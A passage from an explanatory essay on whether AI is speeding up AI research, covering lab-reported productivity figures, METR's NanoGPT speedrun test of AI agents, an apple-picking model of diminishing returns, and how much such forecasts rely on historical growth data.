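| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | about 8-fold, from 2024 to spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Staff's estimate of their own speed-up | about 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat people | from 50 per cent for 2025 models to 64 per cent in April 2026 | Anthropic |
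| Share of research computing used to run coding AI | 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Daily spending on coding agents, median researcher | from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

None of these measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. Lines of code are a poor guide to discoveries, and both of OpenAI's figures measure research inputs, not outputs. The share that rose a hundredfold must also have started at 1 per cent or less. If research input is now growing much faster and software progress isn't, r is lower than the older data imply. The figures do show that the laboratories find AI useful enough to spend heavily on it, which is harder to dismiss than a survey answer.

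METR's outside test was less favourable to AI. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and that they made only small contributions. METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each percentage point of extra speed, so $10,000 would have bought roughly 4 per cent from people. This estimate is very uncertain, and contestants had already found the easy improvements.

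The last point may apply to AI research more widely. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with a harvest but can pick only the low-hanging fruit. The robot is very productive in a fresh orchard but soon runs out of fruit it can reach. Its early speed would be a bad guide to how much it could eventually pick, unless each new model could also reach higher.

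Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### How much still depends on the historical curve

Very little of this argument uses the long-run record of growth. Correcting the population estimate for year 1 would not change Davidson's three-year median, the estimates of r or the 15 per cent threshold, so Garfinkel's criticism of the early data doesn't affect them. Neither does the slowdown since 1960. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, still opens with a graph of world GDP over two thousand years, but the graph only illustrates that growth has changed dramatically before, not how hard AI software is to improve.

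The newer work uses the mathematics of earlier growth models. Cunningham and colleagues start from Charles Jones's 1995 research equation and replace the growing human population with AI researchers running on chips. Davidson's 2021 report drew partly on the long-run record of economic growth, but the later models rely only on the part of the argument about machines.

Feedback within AI research can be studied without ancient data. The computing needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half halvings. This record is far better than anything available for the Stone Age, but it covers only seven years, and people did nearly all the research for most of that time. To forecast from it, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that AI effort improves software in the same way human effort did. Von Foerster's equation also fitted its data well, but it failed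 when the relation between population size and growth changed.
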